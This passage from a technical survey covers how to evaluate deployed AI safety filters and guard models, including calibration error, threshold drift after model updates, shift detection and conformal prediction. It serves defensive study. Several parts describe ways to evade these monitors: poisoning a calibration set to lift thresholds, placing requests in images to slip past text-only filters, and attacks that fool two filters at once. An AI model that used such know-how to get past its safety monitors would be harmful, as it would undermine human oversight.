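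Tehabsim and colleagues measured such changes on real prompts. They set thresholds that gave a false positive rate of 5% on Dolly's curated instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. One detector's false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it read. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5% but lowered recall. For a linear probe on Llama 2, average recall over 12 attack families fell from 95% to 71%.

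A small calibration set can't explain all such failures. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds for a filter on AI agents' replies so that none of 192 harmless items raised an alarm. Zero alarms in 192 items is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. On harmless items from new templates, the filter flagged 7.8% of replies from one model and 35.9% from another.

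Traffic also changes from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies monitors meant to detect customers who try to copy a model through its answers. Thresholds meant to flag 1% of normal weeks flagged 12% of later normal weeks. Content filters are a different case, but testing their thresholds on later weeks than those used to set them seems sensible.

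### Does the filter know when it is wrong?

A filter is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ items into bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

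If a filter averages 95% confidence and 85% accuracy on half of the items, and 65% for both on the other half, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 5%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.4% on responses and 14.4% on prompts, the latter from WildGuard. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. On a set of jailbreaks, it had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

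Newer results are somewhat better. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE of 8.75% on held-out benchmarks for its own guard model, and finds that Qwen3Guard's confidence is less reliable even though it is one of the strongest classifiers. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's decision is right. On unseen datasets, these models ranked decisions well, but even the best had an ECE of 20.6%, so their outputs are more useful for choosing which decisions to review than as probabilities.

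*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard trained only on labels. A similar reasoning guard had the same problem as the one Na tested, with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1.

A filter with a low ECE on a benchmark can still be badly calibrated in use. If half of the benchmark is harmful, a calibrated score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that an exchange is harmful. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.09%. As with accuracy, a filter that catches nothing can have a perfect ECE on this traffic, by giving every exchange a 0.01% chance of being harmful.

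### Random noise and real model updates

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that stayed confident after it stopped working. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, scaled to length 1, and added random noise to the test embeddings to simulate a model update. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$ in each dimension, they report that AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance. Mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. (Other figures in the paper put that share nearer 80%.) Confidence stayed high because the noise often changed a score's sign without bringing it closer to zero. An operator who watched only the average confidence could easily have missed the drop in AUC.

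Random noise is a poor stand-in for a real model update. Sahoo and colleagues describe the change as a rotation of about 1°, but independent noise in 896 dimensions has a typical length of $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, compared with 1 for the embedding, and so rotates it by about 31°. The noise also differs for every text, so it destroys information, whereas a model update applies the same new function to every text and may keep the information in a different form. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

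*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) applied real updates to two language models and left the probes unchanged. Quantisation caused median AUC losses of only 0.002 to 0.006, but fine-tuning caused a loss of at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the signal had usually moved rather than disappeared.

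A fixed threshold may give a very different false positive rate (FPR) after a model update, even when AUC barely changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed across updates between public models, in 18 comparisons. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first set. In the second set, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by half or more in one.

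The operator can correct the threshold without new labels by running the stored harmless prompts that set the original threshold through the updated model and picking the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first set, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But the stored prompts have to be trustworthy. If an attacker slips ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, those ten fill the top 1%, and the new threshold falls among their scores. In such a test, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Correcting for a change in the traffic itself requires fresh prompts instead.

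### Detecting a shift from the scores

An operator can also watch for changes in the scores of live traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference. The monitor computes

$$D = \max_s \big|F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big|,$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$, and raises an alarm when $D$ is too large. In 86.8% of 800 runs with four filters, it raised an alarm only after the shift and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, this took about 40 items on average.

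This was an easy test, because each stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where a constant share of the stream was shifted, that share had to be about 20% for the monitor to detect the change 80% of the time. A test that adds up small deviations lowered the required share to 4%, but took about 930 items. If harmful traffic rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, it would still be far below both levels.

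The monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic became more varied, until Leong reset its threshold using that traffic. The monitor also missed successful attacks on the filter it monitored in 38 of 40 runs, because those attacks gave harmful prompts scores like those of harmless ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct one. The operator picks an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$, such as 10%, and then:

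1. collects $n$ labelled examples that the filter didn't train on;
2. gives each a nonconformity score, which is one minus the probability that the filter assigned to the correct label;
3. sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(n+1)\rceil$, called $q$;
4. for each new item, keeps every label whose nonconformity score is at most $q$.

With 99 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th lowest score. Suppose it is 0.7. If the filter gives a new prompt a 20% chance of being harmful, "harmful" has a nonconformity score of 0.8, which is above $q$, so the set contains only "harmless". At 60%, the set contains both labels, and the operator can send the prompt to a person.

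The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 examples and the new item is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new item's nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds even if the filter is poor, though a poor filter will often leave both labels in the set.

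The operator of a safety filter should apply the method to each class separately, because otherwise the sets could be right 99.99% of the time and still be wrong for every harmful item. Applied to harmless items alone, the method gives a score threshold for flagging. It needs at least 999 harmless examples to guarantee an average FPR of at most 0.1%, and with exactly 999 it flags only items that score above all of them.

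Exchangeability fails when the traffic changes. One repair is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. Leong tried this after each alarm, using a second classifier to estimate the weights from embeddings. The method needs labels for the original calibration examples but no new ones. For one filter built on DeBERTa, paraphrased harmful prompts cut coverage (the share of sets containing the correct label) from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%.

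For the other three filters, reweighting recovered at most 10 points. The second classifier could separate old texts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the same minimum weight. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed this for Llama Guard 3 on one type of shift, raising coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%.

The test also disadvantaged the method, because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. Weighting harmless examples differently can't show how a filter scores harmful ones. Leong didn't measure how often the sets contained both labels, so some of the recovered coverage may have come from sending more items to review.

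Reweighting also can't help when the correct label for the same text changes, as it does under a new policy. *Available Guardrails* (2026) finds that a related method needs new labels in that case. Even with them, the system abstained on every input once the change was large enough.

Online versions adjust the error setting after each item. In a method by Gibbs and Candès (2021), which Leong leaves for future work, the setting $\alpha_t$ takes the place of $\varepsilon$ and changes by the rule

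$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the set left out the correct label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten is wrong. The long-run error rate therefore approaches 10% even if the traffic keeps changing. But the rule needs the correct label for every item, and operators usually learn the labels only of items that the filter flagged. If they used only those, the rule would respond to false alarms and never to misses.

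### Shadow deployment and audits

In a shadow deployment, such as Anthropic's month-long test of its final system, a new filter scores live traffic but can't block anything. The share of traffic it flags usually gives a rough estimate of its false positive rate.

A shadow deployment also makes it possible to compare two filters with little labelling. Suppose the old filter flags 1,000 exchanges, the new one flags 800, and both flag 600 of the same exchanges. Reviewers need to label only the 400 that the old filter alone flagged and the 200 that the new one alone flagged. Subtracting the number of harmful exchanges in one group from the number in the other shows how many more harmful exchanges one filter catches. The comparison does not reveal harmful exchanges that both filters miss. It also does not show how attackers would adapt, since they have no reason to adapt to a filter that blocks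 nothing.

To find misses, reviewers have to audit unflagged traffic. If a share $p$ of unflagged items is harmful, and $p$ is small, estimating it to within a fraction $r$ of its true value with 95% confidence takes about

$$\left(\frac{1.96}{r}\right)^2\frac{1}{p}$$

randomly chosen items. In the first section's example, the filter misses five harmful exchanges in a million. Estimating that rate to within half of its true value would take about 3.1 million labels. Even a 95% chance of finding a single miss takes about 600,000.

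Sampling by score can reduce this number. Reviewers take a larger share of the items just below the threshold and correct for it afterwards, so a miss that had a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20. The saving depends on where the misses are. This table assumes the best possible split between the top-scoring 1% of unflagged items and the rest:

| Share of misses in the top-scoring 1% | Labels needed |
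|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 3.1 million |
| 80% | 880,000 |
| 98% | 180,000 |
| 100% | 31,000 |

Sampling by score therefore works well only if the filter was unsure about nearly everything it missed. A different filter's scores can help find confident misses. Leong took 49 attack prompts that the DeBERTa filter scored as safe. Llama Guard's score was unusually far from DeBERTa's on 37 of them, and another filter's score was unusually far from it on 46. But an attack that targeted two related filters at once got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

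If reviewers wrongly called one harmless item in 1,000 harmful, the random audit would produce about 3,100 false misses alongside 15 real ones, so every apparent miss needs a second check.

### Who refused the request?

Counting the harmful requests that a system answers doesn't measure its filter either, because the guarded model refuses some requests by itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two kinds of refusal. When their filter blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so they could count the filter's refusals by exact match. They placed WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two models that accept images, and sent 100 harmful prompts in each test:

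| What WildGuard read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The encoded attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The setup in the last row can't occur in deployment, because an attacker who encodes a request doesn't also send the plain version. That evaluation gives the filter information it wouldn't have in use.

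Counting the model's own refusals as the filter's can hide a complete failure of the filter. When harmful requests were placed in images, one model with a text-only filter refused 91 of 100, but the filter blocked none of them. With a filter that also reads images, all 100 were refused, 99 of them by the filter. On Pixtral, a model that often answers such requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with the filter that reads images. An operator who switched from the first model to Pixtral would discover that the text-only filter had never worked on images.

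The filter's share of refusals can also overstate its value, since it may block requests that the model would have refused anyway. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30% of the encoded attacks but lowered their success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points. An operator can estimate this difference by logging which component refused each request and privately running the model on a sample of blocked requests to see how many it would have answered.
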